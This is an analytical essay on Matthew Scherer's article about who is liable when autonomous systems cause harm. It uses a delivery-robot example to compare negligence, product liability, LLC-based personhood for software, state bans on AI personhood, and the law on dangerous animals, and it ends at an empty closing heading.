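# Scherer's "Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues": who is liable when an autonomous system does harm

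## The article and the question it asks

*Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) is a law review article by Matthew Scherer, a lawyer in the United States, about the legal status of autonomous systems. These are machines or programs that act without a human directing each step, such as driverless cars and programs that trade shares. When a human driver hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian's lawyer knows whom to sue. It is much less clear who, if anyone, has to compensate a person hurt by a machine that did something nobody told it to do and perhaps nobody expected. Scherer asks what an autonomous system is legally, and which existing body of law should govern the harm it causes.

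### From blog posts to article

In 2016 Scherer worked at the law firm Buchanan Angeli Altschul & Sullivan and ran the blog Law and AI. That June he started a series of short posts about what courts might compare an AI system to. The opening post, *Digital Analogues (Intro)* (2016), first appeared in an online publication of Arizona State University's Center for Science and the Imagination, and was also published by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of AI. Scherer begins by asking how a legal system can make sure that victims get paid "if (read: when)" an AI system causes physical or economic harm.

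In May and June 2017, Scherer wrote a second set of three posts on a narrower matter. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, had argued since 2014 that software could already obtain the practical powers of a legal person by controlling a limited liability company (LLC), a US business form that is a legal person and shields its owners from its debts. Scherer disputed this reading of the LLC statutes in the posts and then in an article in the Nevada Law Journal. Bayern (2019) answered both the posts and the article in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* The law school repository at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas dates the article to 2018, while Bayern cites it as 2019. These are the same article, which starts at page 259 of volume 19.

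According to Bayern, Scherer opens with a dictionary definition of law as something that orders human activities and relations, uses business corporations to introduce the idea of a legal person, and then spends about a dozen pages on LLC statutes. Scherer also considers models drawn from wild animals, children, employees and agents.

Scherer denies that software could acquire legal powers by taking over an LLC with no owners, because he holds that an LLC stops being an LLC once its last owner has left. Bayern thinks the criticism's main force comes instead from a sense that the scheme is too crazy for courts to tolerate, but his summary needs some caution because he is the target of the criticism. Scherer's earlier posts are also not a reliable guide to every detail of the article. In 2017 he argued that the wording of New York's statute strongly suggested that only humans could manage an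 LLC. In the article, as Bayern notes, he made the milder point that the legislature intended humans to have ultimate control.

If an autonomous system cannot be a legal person, nobody can sue it. A person it injures will be compensated only if some human or company is held liable for what it did.

### Grounds of liability

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. Humans are legal persons, and so are companies. A shopper who slips on a wet supermarket floor, for example, sues the supermarket company, not its shareholders. In *If AI Systems Can Be “Persons,” What Rights Should They Have?* (2016), Scherer could think of only one ground rule for the concept, which is that a legal person can sue and be sued. Robots can do neither. They are property, as Roger Michalski explains in *How to Sue a Robot* (2018), so a person hurt by a robot has to sue its owner.

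Once a claimant has found someone to sue, they also need a reason why that defendant should pay. The usual reason is negligence, which makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. For example, a driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is negligent, but one who was driving at a sensible speed and skidded on ice that no one could have seen owes the cyclist nothing, however bad the injury.

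Under strict liability, a defendant has to pay for harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. For example, a contractor who clears rock with explosives generally has to pay for a neighbour's cracked wall, even if the crew laid the charge perfectly.

Product liability covers harm from defective products, such as a new toaster that catches fire because of bad wiring. In *Digital Analogues (Part 2)* (2016), Scherer explains that American law usually makes this liability strict, so a company that designed, made or sold the defective product is liable even if it was not negligent. The claimant still has to show a defect.

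Vicarious liability makes one person liable for a wrong committed by another because of the relationship between them. If a pizzeria's employee runs a red light on a delivery and hits someone, the pizzeria is liable, even though its owner was in the kitchen. Vicarious liability applies only if the other person committed a wrong, which in this example is the employee's bad driving.

### A delivery robot

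Suppose a firm owns and operates a delivery robot that learns from its rounds, so its movements depend partly on what it has encountered in the streets. After a year without incident, the robot makes a manoeuvre it has never made before and knocks down a passer-by, whose medical bills and lost earnings come to $200,000. The developer had taken reasonable care in designing and testing the robot, as had the firm in maintaining and supervising it.

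Under ordinary negligence law, the passer-by recovers nothing and bears the whole $200,000 loss. A negligence claim needs a defendant who fell short of reasonable care, and by assumption neither the developer nor the firm did. Nor can the passer-by sue the robot for carelessness, since it is not a legal person. Negligence law is working as intended here, and the same rule protects the careful driver on the ice. But the result is harder to accept in the robot's case, because the firm chose to send out a machine whose behaviour would change with experience, and it had a year of deliveries from it.

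A real claimant would dispute the assumption that everyone took care. The developer would probably respond that the accident happened in so novel or obscure a way that nobody could have foreseen it. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law and AI agents (software that pursues goals by taking actions), argues that this defence puts responsibility in the wrong place. A court that agreed could ask whether the developer should have guarded against collisions with pedestrians in general, however this one came about, and might then find that the developer had not taken enough care. But that would change the facts of the case. If the developer did take every reasonable precaution, a broader view of what was foreseeable would not make anyone negligent.

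Product liability looks more promising, because it does not depend on carelessness. In 2016 Scherer had the impression, from talking to other lawyers, that courts would apply its ordinary rules to AI systems. He thought strict liability was fair for mostly predictable technologies but was less sure about systems that learn. Their behaviour, he pointed out, depends partly on what happens to them after the sale, when their makers no longer control them. The passer-by's lawyer would argue that a robot able to learn a dangerous manoeuvre was defective from the day it shipped. The developer's lawyer would argue that the robot was sound when it left the factory, as a year of safe deliveries shows, and that it learned the manoeuvre on the firm's rounds. It is hard to say in the abstract who would win, and without proof of a defect the passer-by would recover nothing.

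### The 2016 proposal

Scherer had examined the legal problem of learning systems in more depth in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology. One of his examples is C-Path, a machine-learning program that studied tissue samples from breast cancer patients. Pathologists suspected that the supportive tissue around a tumour might add to what the cancer cells showed about a patient's prospects. C-Path's analysis showed that the surrounding tissue was the better indicator, contrary to prevailing medical opinion. People build such systems in large part to get results like this. So a developer who did not foresee a particular act may still have intended, in a general way, that the system do things no one foresaw.

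That creates a problem with causation. A superseding cause is a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability, even though the wrongdoer's conduct was one of the causes of the harm. Scherer suggests that courts could treat a learning system's experiences after it leaves the developer as a superseding cause, and that victims might then have no way to obtain compensation. The gap could therefore be wider than the delivery robot example suggests, because even a developer whose careless design contributed to the injury might escape liability if a court decided that the robot's year on the streets was a superseding cause.

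Scherer did not think the problem had grown large by 2016. A chess program might make a surprising move, but it was still only playing chess. He expected surprises to become more frequent and more serious as systems became more versatile. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) describes today's systems as more autonomous and more unpredictable than ever.

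Scherer proposed that a new government agency certify AI systems. Manufacturers and operators of certified systems would have only limited liability for harm, while those of uncertified systems would face strict liability. If the delivery robot were uncertified, the passer-by would receive $200,000 without having to prove that anyone had been careless. If it were certified, the payment would depend on the limits on liability. The scheme would give developers a reason to submit to review without forcing them to. The legislature would set the guiding principles, and the agency would write the detailed rules because it can hire experts. Courts would allocate responsibility after something had gone wrong, which Scherer thought was what they do best.

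### Why courts, and why by analogy

The scheme needs a statute. In the first of the "Digital Analogues" posts, published the same year, Scherer wrote that Congress seemed unlikely to pass legislation on AI liability in the near future. Injured people would sue anyway, and courts would have to decide their cases without waiting for Congress. Common-law courts usually deal with something new by comparing it with something older, and they would do the same with AI.

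The common law is the body of rules that judges have built up through their decisions, and it includes much of US accident law. When no earlier decision fits a dispute exactly, a judge can look for a settled case that resembles it, work out which shared features explain the rule in that case, and apply the same rule. New York's highest court did this in 1896, in *Adams v. New Jersey Steamboat Co.* A thief had stolen money from a passenger's locked cabin on an overnight boat, and the passenger had no proof that the company was careless. Innkeepers were already strictly liable for their guests' belongings. The court reasoned that a traveller who pays for a private cabin relies on the steamboat company much as a hotel guest relies on the innkeeper, so it held the company strictly liable too. The passenger would have lost if the court had found the boat more like a railway sleeping car, because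 sleeping-car operators were not strictly liable.

The delivery robot raises the same kind of dispute, with more possible analogies. It was manufactured and sold, which points to product liability. Like an animal, it moves about on its own and its keeper cannot fully predict what it will do. It also does work that the firm would otherwise have paid an employee to do. All of these descriptions are true, but they lead to different rules, and the choice of rule determines whether the passer-by is compensated for the $200,000 loss or has to bear it. Analogy gives a judge a method and a stock of tested rules, but the judge still has to decide which resemblance matters, and that requires some view of the old rule's purpose.

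Scherer's 2016 list consisted of corporations, animals, employees, children and prisoners. Under the prisoner model, which is unlike the others, an AI system would begin with the full civil rights of a human being and lose some of them if it broke the law. Society could put it on a form of probation with extra supervision, restrict its freedom to operate or, in the extreme, impose a digital equivalent of the death penalty. Scherer called the approach "recklessly forward-thinking" and thought it would be difficult in practice to punish a system that runs in the cloud or across several jurisdictions. The model also does little for the injured passer-by, because switching off the robot would not pay the hospital bill.

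Scherer acknowledged that the choice between analogies is not purely legal. He wrote that a reader's preference most likely depends on how sceptical they are of AI and whether they find it morally acceptable to recognise personhood in an artificial system. People still argue in these terms. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026) presents the basic decision as whether AI systems are more like tools or more like nonhuman animals, and favours tools, so that ordinary product liability would continue to apply.

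Liebman (2026) reports in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that Idaho and Utah have passed statutes barring courts, agencies and lawmakers from recognising AI as a legal person. A judge in either state therefore could not treat the robot as a small corporation with its own bank account, and would have to find a human or a company to hold liable. The ban does not by itself settle who pays for the passer-by's injuries. Nor do these state laws refute Scherer's forecast, which was about liability legislation from Congress.

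## Legal personhood for autonomous systems

Software might become a legal person under existing business law, or a legislature might grant it that status. Scherer and Bayern disagree about whether existing statutes, correctly interpreted, allow the first. Whether legislatures should grant the status is a policy question, and in 2016 Scherer was more open to the idea than his later attack on the LLC scheme suggests.

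### Bayern's four steps

Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, observed that Bitcoin lets a program hold and spend something of value without a bank account in anybody's name. Software that manages a network of vending machines could in effect have its own money. It still could not own the machines or sign a lease, because it is not a legal person, but an LLC can do both. Bayern uses personhood to mean only the ability to make contracts, own property, sue and be sued, and leaves out constitutional rights such as free speech.

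In his 2019 reply to Scherer, Bayern sets out the technique in four steps:

1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member, the legal term for an LLC's owner.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement, the private contract that sets a company's internal rules. Under this one, the company acts as the software determines.
3. The founder transfers the machine, and any intellectual property it depends on, to the LLC.
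4. The founder leaves. The LLC now has no members, and its operating agreement still gives legal effect to the software's decisions.

The software does not have to be intelligent. An online broker for cloud computing would do. The company would need a way to hire a lawyer, since it could lose a lawsuit by default if it didn't respond, but the founder could put one on retainer before leaving. The state could still regulate the company or have it dissolved.

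Steps 1 and 3 are ordinary business. One could object to step 2 that an agreement to do whatever a program determines is too vague to enforce, but Bayern answers that courts enforce much vaguer contracts. According to the law firm Smith, Gambrell & Russell (2025), a New York appeals court later held, in 2024 and again in February 2025, that an operating agreement does not bind an LLC that has not signed it. Stradley Ronon's *Drawing the Line* contrasts this with the rule in Delaware and in states that follow the uniform LLC act. A founder in New York could presumably sign on the company's behalf before leaving, so the rulings do not block the scheme, though they make it easier to get wrong.

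### Can the last member leave?

Scherer objects to step 4. As Bayern reports it, the main argument rests on definitions. New York's statute, in the text published by the New York State Senate, defines an LLC as an "unincorporated organization of one or more persons". Once the last member has gone, the organization has no persons left and no longer fits the definition. The statute also has an LLC managed by its members or managers, and Scherer infers that an LLC must always have members or managers.

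Bayern replies that a definition explains a word and does not override the sections that lay down rules. New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and a separate section lets an LLC that has lost its last member continue for 180 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement" (quoted in Bayern, 2019, *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*). If a company can spend 180 days without members and still be an LLC, the definition cannot mean that an LLC ends when its last member leaves.

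That defeats the strict version of Scherer's argument, but it does not show that a founder may make the period last forever. A period that starts when the last member leaves reads more naturally as a deadline for finding a replacement than as permission never to look for one. New York also requires an LLC to have at least one member when it is formed, as the text in Counsel Stack's *Formation* shows. A New York judge who wanted to side with Scherer could cite both points.

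Scherer's position is weaker elsewhere. More than twenty states base their LLC law on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute. In the text that KEYTLaw reproduces, the act defines an LLC as "an entity formed under this [act]", a definition that does not mention members. The act also lets lawyers form LLCs with no members, known as shelf companies, and hold them until a client wants one. Virginia allows this too, and sets no default time limit for replacing a last member who leaves. Bayern accepts that a shelf company, which is intended for a future owner, differs from a company run by software. But the provision for shelf companies shows that the drafters had considered LLCs without members.

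Under the uniform act, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Scherer argued in 2017 that the operating agreement could not change when an LLC must dissolve, because the act did not expressly allow it to. Bayern points out that an agreement may change any rule except those the act lists, and the 90-day rule is not on the list. The official comment on the dissolution section confirms that its rules are only defaults, except those on dissolution by a court or by the state. This is Bayern's best reply, and it seems to answer the objection fully.

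Bayern adds that even dissolution would not end the company at once. It begins a winding-up period, which can last years, while the company collects what it is owed, pays its debts and defends lawsuits. Scherer had quoted a 1934 New York decision to support the view that dissolution means a corporation's "utter extinction", but the state's highest court reversed that decision the following year. Bayern is right on the law, but the point does not help his scheme much, because a company in winding up exists to close its affairs. A robot firm in that position could not go on delivering parcels for long.

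A founder could also avoid the argument about memberless companies by creating two LLCs, making each a member of the other and then leaving both. Each company then has a member that is a legal person, which satisfies even New York's definition. Corporate law generally prevents shares held circularly from voting, but LLC statutes usually have no such rule.

The founder could also keep human members but make them powerless. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, mostly strangers to one another, in which any decision needs the agreement of 990. Twenty members accept a small fee to vote no on everything. At most 980 can then agree, so no decision can pass and the software keeps operating as before. A court can dissolve a deadlocked LLC if a member asks, but courts rarely do. Scherer's arguments about memberless companies do not apply to either device.

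### Would a court call it absurd?

Scherer's remaining objection is that courts would reject the result as absurd whatever the text allows. Bayern says he would happily give up a literal reading that led to bad results, but he asks who would sue, and over what. He imagines a robot's LLC buying a house for $350,000. Eight months later, the house is worth $390,000 and the neighbours discover that a robot runs the company that owns it. Nobody has lost anything, and it is not obvious what a court should do, or whether the seller should get the house back and also keep the money.

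Nobody is hurt in the example Bayern chose. If the LLC owned the delivery robot instead, an injured passer-by would have a strong reason to challenge the arrangement, because a court that disregarded the company might let them reach the founder's own money. A judge faced with an injured claimant and a company with almost no assets would also be much more likely to find the result intolerable. Bayern sets aside whether software-run companies would make fraud too hard to police, a problem that might also influence a court. He quotes the law professor Lynn LoPucki, who wrote in 2018 that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting Bayern's premises.

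Bayern also argues that an idea cannot be absurd when scholars and parliaments are seriously debating it, and cites a European proposal to create a new legal status for robots. But that proposal would change the law, so it is odd evidence of what existing law permits.

Bayern has the stronger argument on the statutory texts, clearly in the uniform-act states and less clearly in New York. How a court would react is still uncertain. He cites no case in which a judge has upheld a memberless LLC run by software, and Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, reports that no court has yet granted an AI system personhood.

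State laws have since diverged. Vermont had already authorised LLCs that use blockchain technology for some or all of their governance, and Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, found that several states had changed their law to accommodate businesses operated entirely through computer code. Idaho and Utah, however, have banned AI personhood. Such a ban probably does not block Bayern's scheme, because the legal person in it is the LLC and not the software. Idaho's law, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Personhood Status* (2026), also preserves the status of business entities that the state recognised before July 2022. Liebman notes that another scholar, Linda Halsey, has urged Idaho to repeal its ban because it conflicts with the corporate personhood of companies operated through AI.

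A Missouri Senate bill addresses the issue more directly. It would bar AI from owning property and from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company (Didonna, 2026, *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*). A founder might still get around it by appointing a human manager with a contractual duty to follow the software, or by forming the company in another state. American courts generally apply the law of the state that created a company to its internal governance, so Bayern thinks a single willing state would be enough.

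### The corporate model

Scherer disputed the idea that AI personhood already existed by accident, but in 2016 he thought there might be good reasons to create it on purpose, drawn from the history of the corporation. In the Middle Ages a company generally had no legal existence apart from its owners, who could lose everything they had if it failed. Few people would invest in a business they did not closely control, so companies stayed small. Colonial trade and then the Industrial Revolution needed much more capital. The modern corporation made it possible to raise this capital by giving the company its own legal existence and limiting each shareholder's loss to the amount invested.

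Scherer saw a similar problem in strict product liability, which gives manufacturers an incentive to restrict how much their systems can learn after the sale. The developer of the delivery robot, for example, could freeze its software before shipping. The robot would then not have invented the manoeuvre that hurt the passer-by, but it also would not have learned which pavements are crowded at the end of the school day. Scherer thought legal personhood, with limited liability for designers, manufacturers and owners, might remove this incentive.

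Scherer suggested that lawmakers could decide separately which rights to grant an AI system as a legal person. The right to own property would matter most, since a system with its own assets could pay victims. Lawmakers could decide separately whether to grant rights to political speech and religious freedom, which American law extends in some measure to corporations. Scherer also had a serious doubt about the model, because people can reassure themselves that humans control a corporation, but they could not do so if the legal person were itself an AI system.

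Kalantry rejects the economic argument. She writes that AI companies are already innovating quickly with enormous funding, so fear of liability is not necessarily holding them back, and that protection from liability would probably make them less careful. This answers the general claim that AI needs a liability shield to attract investment. It answers Scherer's narrower point less well, because a well-funded company might still choose to sell a robot that stops learning on the day it ships. Neither writer offers evidence on whether product liability leads companies to do this.

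But limiting liability does not require personhood. Scherer's own certification scheme would have done it while the systems remained property.

Scherer's prisoner model goes much further than the corporate one because it starts from full civil rights. Its benefit is that it provides a way to restrain a dangerous system, but a regulator could do that by suspending a robot's permission to operate, without first treating the robot as a citizen.

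### A robot with $10,000

If the law made the delivery robot a legal person on the corporate model, and the firm put $10,000 into its account, the passer-by could sue the robot. They would still need a rule that made the robot liable, which personhood alone does not supply. Even if the court found such a rule and ordered the robot to pay the full $200,000, the passer-by would collect only $10,000, and limited liability would protect both the firm and the developer from having to pay the remaining $190,000.

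That is better than ordinary negligence law, under which they would receive nothing, but much worse than a rule that made the firm itself pay. The firm can already get a similar result by putting the robot into an ordinary subsidiary with $10,000 in the bank.

Corporate law has a partial remedy for this. A court can "pierce the veil" of a company and make its owners pay if they misused it. Scherer gave the example of shareholders who knowingly put in too little money to cover the company's debts. The passer-by would argue that $10,000 was always too little for a heavy machine on a public street. But courts seldom pierce the veil, as Kalantry points out, and they would find it even harder with a memberless LLC, which has no current owner to pursue.

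If the law required each robot to hold $200,000 in capital, that would cover this passer-by's claim in full. But the account would be empty if a second accident on the same scale happened before anyone refilled it, and a firm with 500 robots would have to leave $100 million idle. Compulsory insurance is cheaper because it spreads the risk. If one robot in a thousand caused a $200,000 injury each year, the average cost would be $200 per robot, plus the insurer's expenses.

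Kalantry doubts that either requirement would be adequate. The technology is new, so nobody knows how much harm it can do, and lawmakers could easily set the minimum too low. The companies behind an AI system will nearly always have more money than they have set aside for it, so victims would do better to sue the companies. The first objection applies to any compulsory insurance for robots, whoever has to buy it. The second is an objection to personhood itself, because a law could require insurance without making the system a legal person, as the law already does with cars, and leave the firm liable for anything above the policy limit.

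### Electronic persons and state bans

The European Parliament made the best-known official proposal for robot personhood in 2017, when it asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The Parliament shared Scherer's concern about who pays when a machine decides for itself. Its proposal also faces the same difficulty, because an electronic person can pay for damage only if it has enough money. In an October 2020 resolution on civil liability for AI, the Parliament reversed its position and said that giving AI systems legal personality was not necessary.

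American legislators have mostly opposed legal personhood for AI. Idaho was the first state to ban it, in 2022, and Utah followed in 2024. Some lists add North Dakota, but Liebman explains that its legislature removed the prohibition from the bill before passing it in 2023, leaving only a general definition of "person". Tennessee enacted a law in April 2026 that excludes AI from its definition of "person", according to the law firm Orrick. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but the bill was still pending on April 21, according to LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026).

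Many of the sponsors are worried about blame. Evans (2025), in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, describes the aim of Ohio's bill as outlawing the defence that "it wasn't me, the AI did it". The aim is reasonable, but a ban on personhood is a roundabout way to achieve it. Kalantry reports that California has dealt with the defence directly, so a defendant there can no longer answer a civil claim by saying that the AI acted autonomously. The California rule would stop the delivery firm from blaming its robot, but it would not make a careful firm negligent.

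Liebman criticises the Idaho and Utah laws for not fitting any leading theory of personhood. The usual theory does not limit personhood to humans, and American law already extends it to corporations, ships and cities. The sponsor of Utah's bill said that it identified personhood "as a human being, and that's it", yet corporations kept their status. This argument shows that the legislators' reasons were poor, but it is not a reason to make a robot a person. Kalantry criticises the same reasoning but still concludes that AI should not have personhood now.

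Others object mainly to the permanence of the bans. In The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Tony Rost accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness. But he cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. None of the laws and bills he examined requires a later review. He would add a clause making the ban expire after ten years unless legislators renewed it. Until then, the ban would still stop companies from shifting blame onto their software. The proposal is modest and hard to argue with, but it concerns what people might one day owe to AI systems and does little for people injured by robots.

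In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) makes a case for limited personhood that does address injury. He argues that autonomous systems can take consequential actions that existing law cannot satisfactorily attribute to a developer, operator or user. He thinks it better to design institutions now than to wait, because the harm could be large and it is uncertain whether such systems are conscious. The delivery robot shows that the gap he describes is real, but a new legal person fills it only if it has money and someone can make it comply.

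Shruti Rajagopalan presses this point in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*. For two thousand years, she argues, nonhuman legal persons have acted through human officeholders. Corporations have directors, and Hindu idols and rivers with legal personality also have people who act for them. These people can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent may have nobody to act for it. Personhood alone would let a claimant name the agent in a lawsuit, but it would give the agent only "a caption without a representative, assets, or a mechanism for cessation".

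She tests five existing grounds of liability and finds that each fails at some point when nobody can identify who built or deployed the agent. She proposes rules borrowed from those for aircraft, ships and driverless cars. Agents would need registration, proof of financial responsibility and a traceable history, and the authorities could suspend them. This seems a better answer than personhood to the lack of an identifiable defendant, and it would also deal with many of the dangers of a memberless LLC.

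However, the delivery robot's developer and owner are both known, so registration would not give the passer-by any new information. Liability insurance pays only what the insured party owes, so the passer-by would still need a rule that made a firm liable even when it had been careful.

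## Liability for animals and for children

For centuries the common law has made even careful owners pay for the harm their wild animals do. Animals are a close legal match for autonomous systems because, as Alexander and colleagues point out, a dog is legally an object even though it can injure people.

### Wolves and Chihuahuas

Someone who keeps a wild animal is strictly liable for harm that comes from the dangerous nature of its kind, however tame the animal seemed. Someone who keeps a domestic animal is strictly liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that this particular animal had a dangerous tendency unusual for its kind. Otherwise, they are liable only for negligence.

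vLex's *Section 12.54 Strict Liability* (2016) quotes an old rule that a Missouri court repeated in 1857: the owner of wild animals "must, at his peril, keep them up safe from doing hurt". In the English case *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog frightened a trained circus elephant, which knocked over a booth and injured a performer. The judge accepted that the elephant was tame, but the circus still had to pay because elephants as a species are dangerous.

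Lawyers sometimes say that the rule for domestic animals gives every dog "one free bite", because the owner learns what the dog is like from its first bite. The idea is ancient. Wilson (2024), in *Governing “Things”*, quotes the biblical law on an ox that gores someone to death. The owner went free if nobody had warned him about the ox before. If someone had, he was to be killed along with it. Many US states now have statutes that make dog owners strictly liable even for the first bite.

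In his 2016 post, Scherer illustrated the two rules with Farmer Jones, whose pet wolf Fang escapes and kills two of Farmer Smith's chickens. Jones has to pay for the chickens even if Fang had always been perfectly tame. If Fang were a Chihuahua, Smith might get nothing unless the dog had shown flashes of violence before. (A separate rule covers straying animals. In California, according to Plaintiff Magazine's *Motor vehicle vs domestic animal*, strict liability applies when an animal trespasses on private property and harms the person in possession of it, though the common law traditionally exempted dogs.)

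In the 2016 post, Scherer suggested that courts might sort AI systems in the same way. Particularly risky systems, such as autonomous weapons, would count as wild, while those that seemed innocuous or had a proven safety record would count as domestic. The 2018 article also deals with animals, and Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, cites it on when a dog's owner is liable for harm the dog causes.

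If the delivery robot counts as a wild animal, the firm pays the passer-by it hit the full $200,000. The firm's care and the robot's year without incident make no difference, because the injury came from the trait that makes a learning machine risky, its ability to move in ways nobody has seen before. If the robot counts as a domestic animal, the passer-by gets nothing, because after a year without incident the firm had no reason to expect the manoeuvre. Only a second victim could use this accident as proof of what the firm knew.

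Lior thinks the distinction adds no clear value, because both rules will most likely lead to strict liability. That may be true of a system with a known history of accidents, but it is wrong about the hard case, a first accident.

Keating, in *Pouring New Wine into Old Skins*, avoids the sorting. He suggests strict liability for self-driving cars, similar to the rule on trespassing animals, because the cars lack moral agency. He argues that responsibility can pass through them but cannot end with them. If a court extended his approach to delivery robots and held the firm liable for its robot, the passer-by would recover in full without having to show that the robot should be classed with wild animals.

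### Who decides what is wild?

Courts classify animals by species, and they have centuries of experience with wolves and dogs. Lior objects that there is no comparable basis for classifying AI. Programmers have trained every system for some task, so all of them are domesticated in a technological sense. Yet even a system with an innocent purpose can be highly unpredictable, and nobody can look inside it to see which class it belongs in. She concludes that any classification would be arbitrary.

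The circus elephant weakens part of this objection, because the law treated it as wild even though it was thoroughly trained. Some animals are also hard to classify, and the law review comment *Walking on the Wild Side* discusses how to classify hybrids of wild and domestic animals, and liability for the harm they do. But unlike a wolf, a robot can become something different between one delivery and the next through a software update.

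That is a particular problem for Scherer's idea of treating systems with a proven safety record as domestic. The delivery robot might well have qualified after its year without incident, in which case the firm would have escaped liability for the accident. Leaving the decision to judges also means that a system would be classified only after it had hurt someone, so its owner would not know beforehand how much insurance to buy. The certification agency that Scherer had proposed could classify systems earlier.

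German law draws a different line, based on what the animal is for. Mayrhofer, whose book *Außervertragliche Haftung für fremde Autonomie* compares liability for humans, animals and machines, distinguishes the strict liability of people who keep pets from the presumed fault of people who keep working animals. A farmer can escape liability for a cow by proving that they took proper care, but a pet owner has no such defence. If the delivery robot is treated as an animal, it is a working animal, so the firm would have to prove that it took proper care. On the facts it could do so, and the passer-by would still lose. In a real dispute, however, the rule would help a claimant who could not obtain the firm's maintenance records.

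### One accident, many copies

Suppose the firm runs 500 robots of the same model. After the accident, it knows that the robot that hit the passer-by is dangerous. It is less clear whether it now knows that the other 499 are dangerous too, or whether another company using the same model knows this about its own robots.

The rule for domestic animals concerns the individual animal. In *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (Court of Appeals of Washington, 2015), a man hurt by a ram argued that rams are dangerous because of their sex, so their owners should be strictly liable even without any warning about a particular ram. The Restatement, an influential summary of American law, had suggested taking such differences within a species into account. The court rejected the argument. As LexPlug's *Jay H. Rhodes v. Rodney MacHugh* explains, it preferred to leave these cases to negligence law, which already requires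 more care with a more dangerous animal.

Copies of a program are much more alike than rams are, so if the manoeuvre came from software that all the robots share, one accident is excellent evidence about the rest. But the rule for domestic animals requires the dangerous tendency to be abnormal for the animal's class, as vLex's *Section 16.17 Wild Animals or Abnormally Dangerous Domestic Animals* (2016) states, and a fault in every copy is normal for that model. Taken literally, the rule would make the firm strictly liable for one abnormal robot but not for 500 equally dangerous ones. A court could avoid this result by comparing the model with other delivery robots, which seems the sensible reading.

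If the robot learned the manoeuvre on its own rounds, the others may never learn it, and the accident is much weaker evidence of how they will behave. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes a similar difficulty with punishing AI agents. Punishing one running copy achieves little because the user can start another, while punishing the whole model penalises copies that did nothing wrong. The problem is more manageable for liability, because if the developer had to report each accident to everyone who owned the model, no owner could later deny knowing about it.

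### Lost money and absent designers

An AI system can cause enormous financial losses without physically injuring anyone, and Scherer had economic harm in mind from the start. The wild-animal rule in the Restatement volume that the Washington court cites, *Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm*, covers physical harm, meaning injury to people and damage to property. The passer-by's lost earnings are included because they result from a bodily injury. If a trading program wiped out a pension fund's savings, the fund would have no claim under this rule, even if the program were classed as a wild animal.

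Nobody designs a wolf, so animal law has no equivalent of an AI system's developer, and it holds the keeper liable. Lior makes the related point that people create AI systems to serve a human purpose, while animals are born with needs and desires of their own.

The passer-by could still bring a negligence or product liability claim against the developer, and the firm might try to recover from the developer what it had paid the passer-by. On the facts of the case, those claims would face the same problems as before. Making the firm pay is still reasonable, because it runs robots as a business, supervises them and can insure against accidents.

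Holding the owner strictly liable would be much less reasonable if she were a pensioner who had bought the robot to fetch her shopping, while the developer rewrote its software every month. According to *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019), strict liability rests on the premise that a person has created a source of danger and can control it. The pensioner can switch the robot off but controls little else about it. A court could perhaps treat the developer as a second keeper for as long as it controlled the updates, although a breeder has no comparable control over a dog it has sold.

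### The Animals Act

Krook, whose main subject is crime, proposes adapting Britain's Animals Act 1971, which replaced the common-law rules on dangerous animals in England and Wales. In one of his examples, a user tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people online to run it. The user did not intend a crime, and the developer did not foresee one.

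Under Krook's proposal, the user would be the agent's "keeper". A user who knew that the agent was of a dangerous kind, and lost control of it, would be strictly liable for what it did. An agent might count as dangerous because it had known criminal tendencies or lacked safeguards. Krook doubts that this would cover every case. An agent may never have done anything dangerous before, so its user would not know of the danger and would not be liable. If misbehaviour is "random and sporadic", any user would struggle to know that the agent was dangerous.

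The doubt is reasonable for the rule as Krook states it, but the Act is stricter. It requires knowledge only for animals that do not belong to a dangerous species, so a tiger's keeper is liable without it. If Parliament classed some kinds of AI agent as dangerous species, their users would be liable even the first time an agent caused unexpected harm. A similar law covering learning robots would make the delivery firm pay the $200,000. Parliament would have to decide which systems to list, and would need to extend the rule to financial loss to help the victims of a pyramid scheme.

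The Act can make keepers liable for unusual behaviour even in ordinary species. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), something frightened a group of horses, which broke out of their field and collided with a car on a main road. The House of Lords held the keepers liable although they had not been negligent. Horses do not normally bolt, but they do when they panic, and the keepers knew that. The passer-by could similarly argue that the firm knew learning robots sometimes improvise in new situations.

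All of these rules depend on there being a keeper. Roman law, as Wilson describes it, released the owner of an escaped bear from liability, because ownership ended with the escape. The common law held the owner liable. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) uses the word "feral" for AI agents that keep running after the people behind them have died. It argues that accountability depends on how the law classifies an animal or an agent, whatever its capabilities, and that nobody is accountable for the harm feral ones do. This gap does not affect the passer-by, because the delivery robot has an owner, but it would matter a great deal to someone injured by software that nobody owned.

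### Owners as parents

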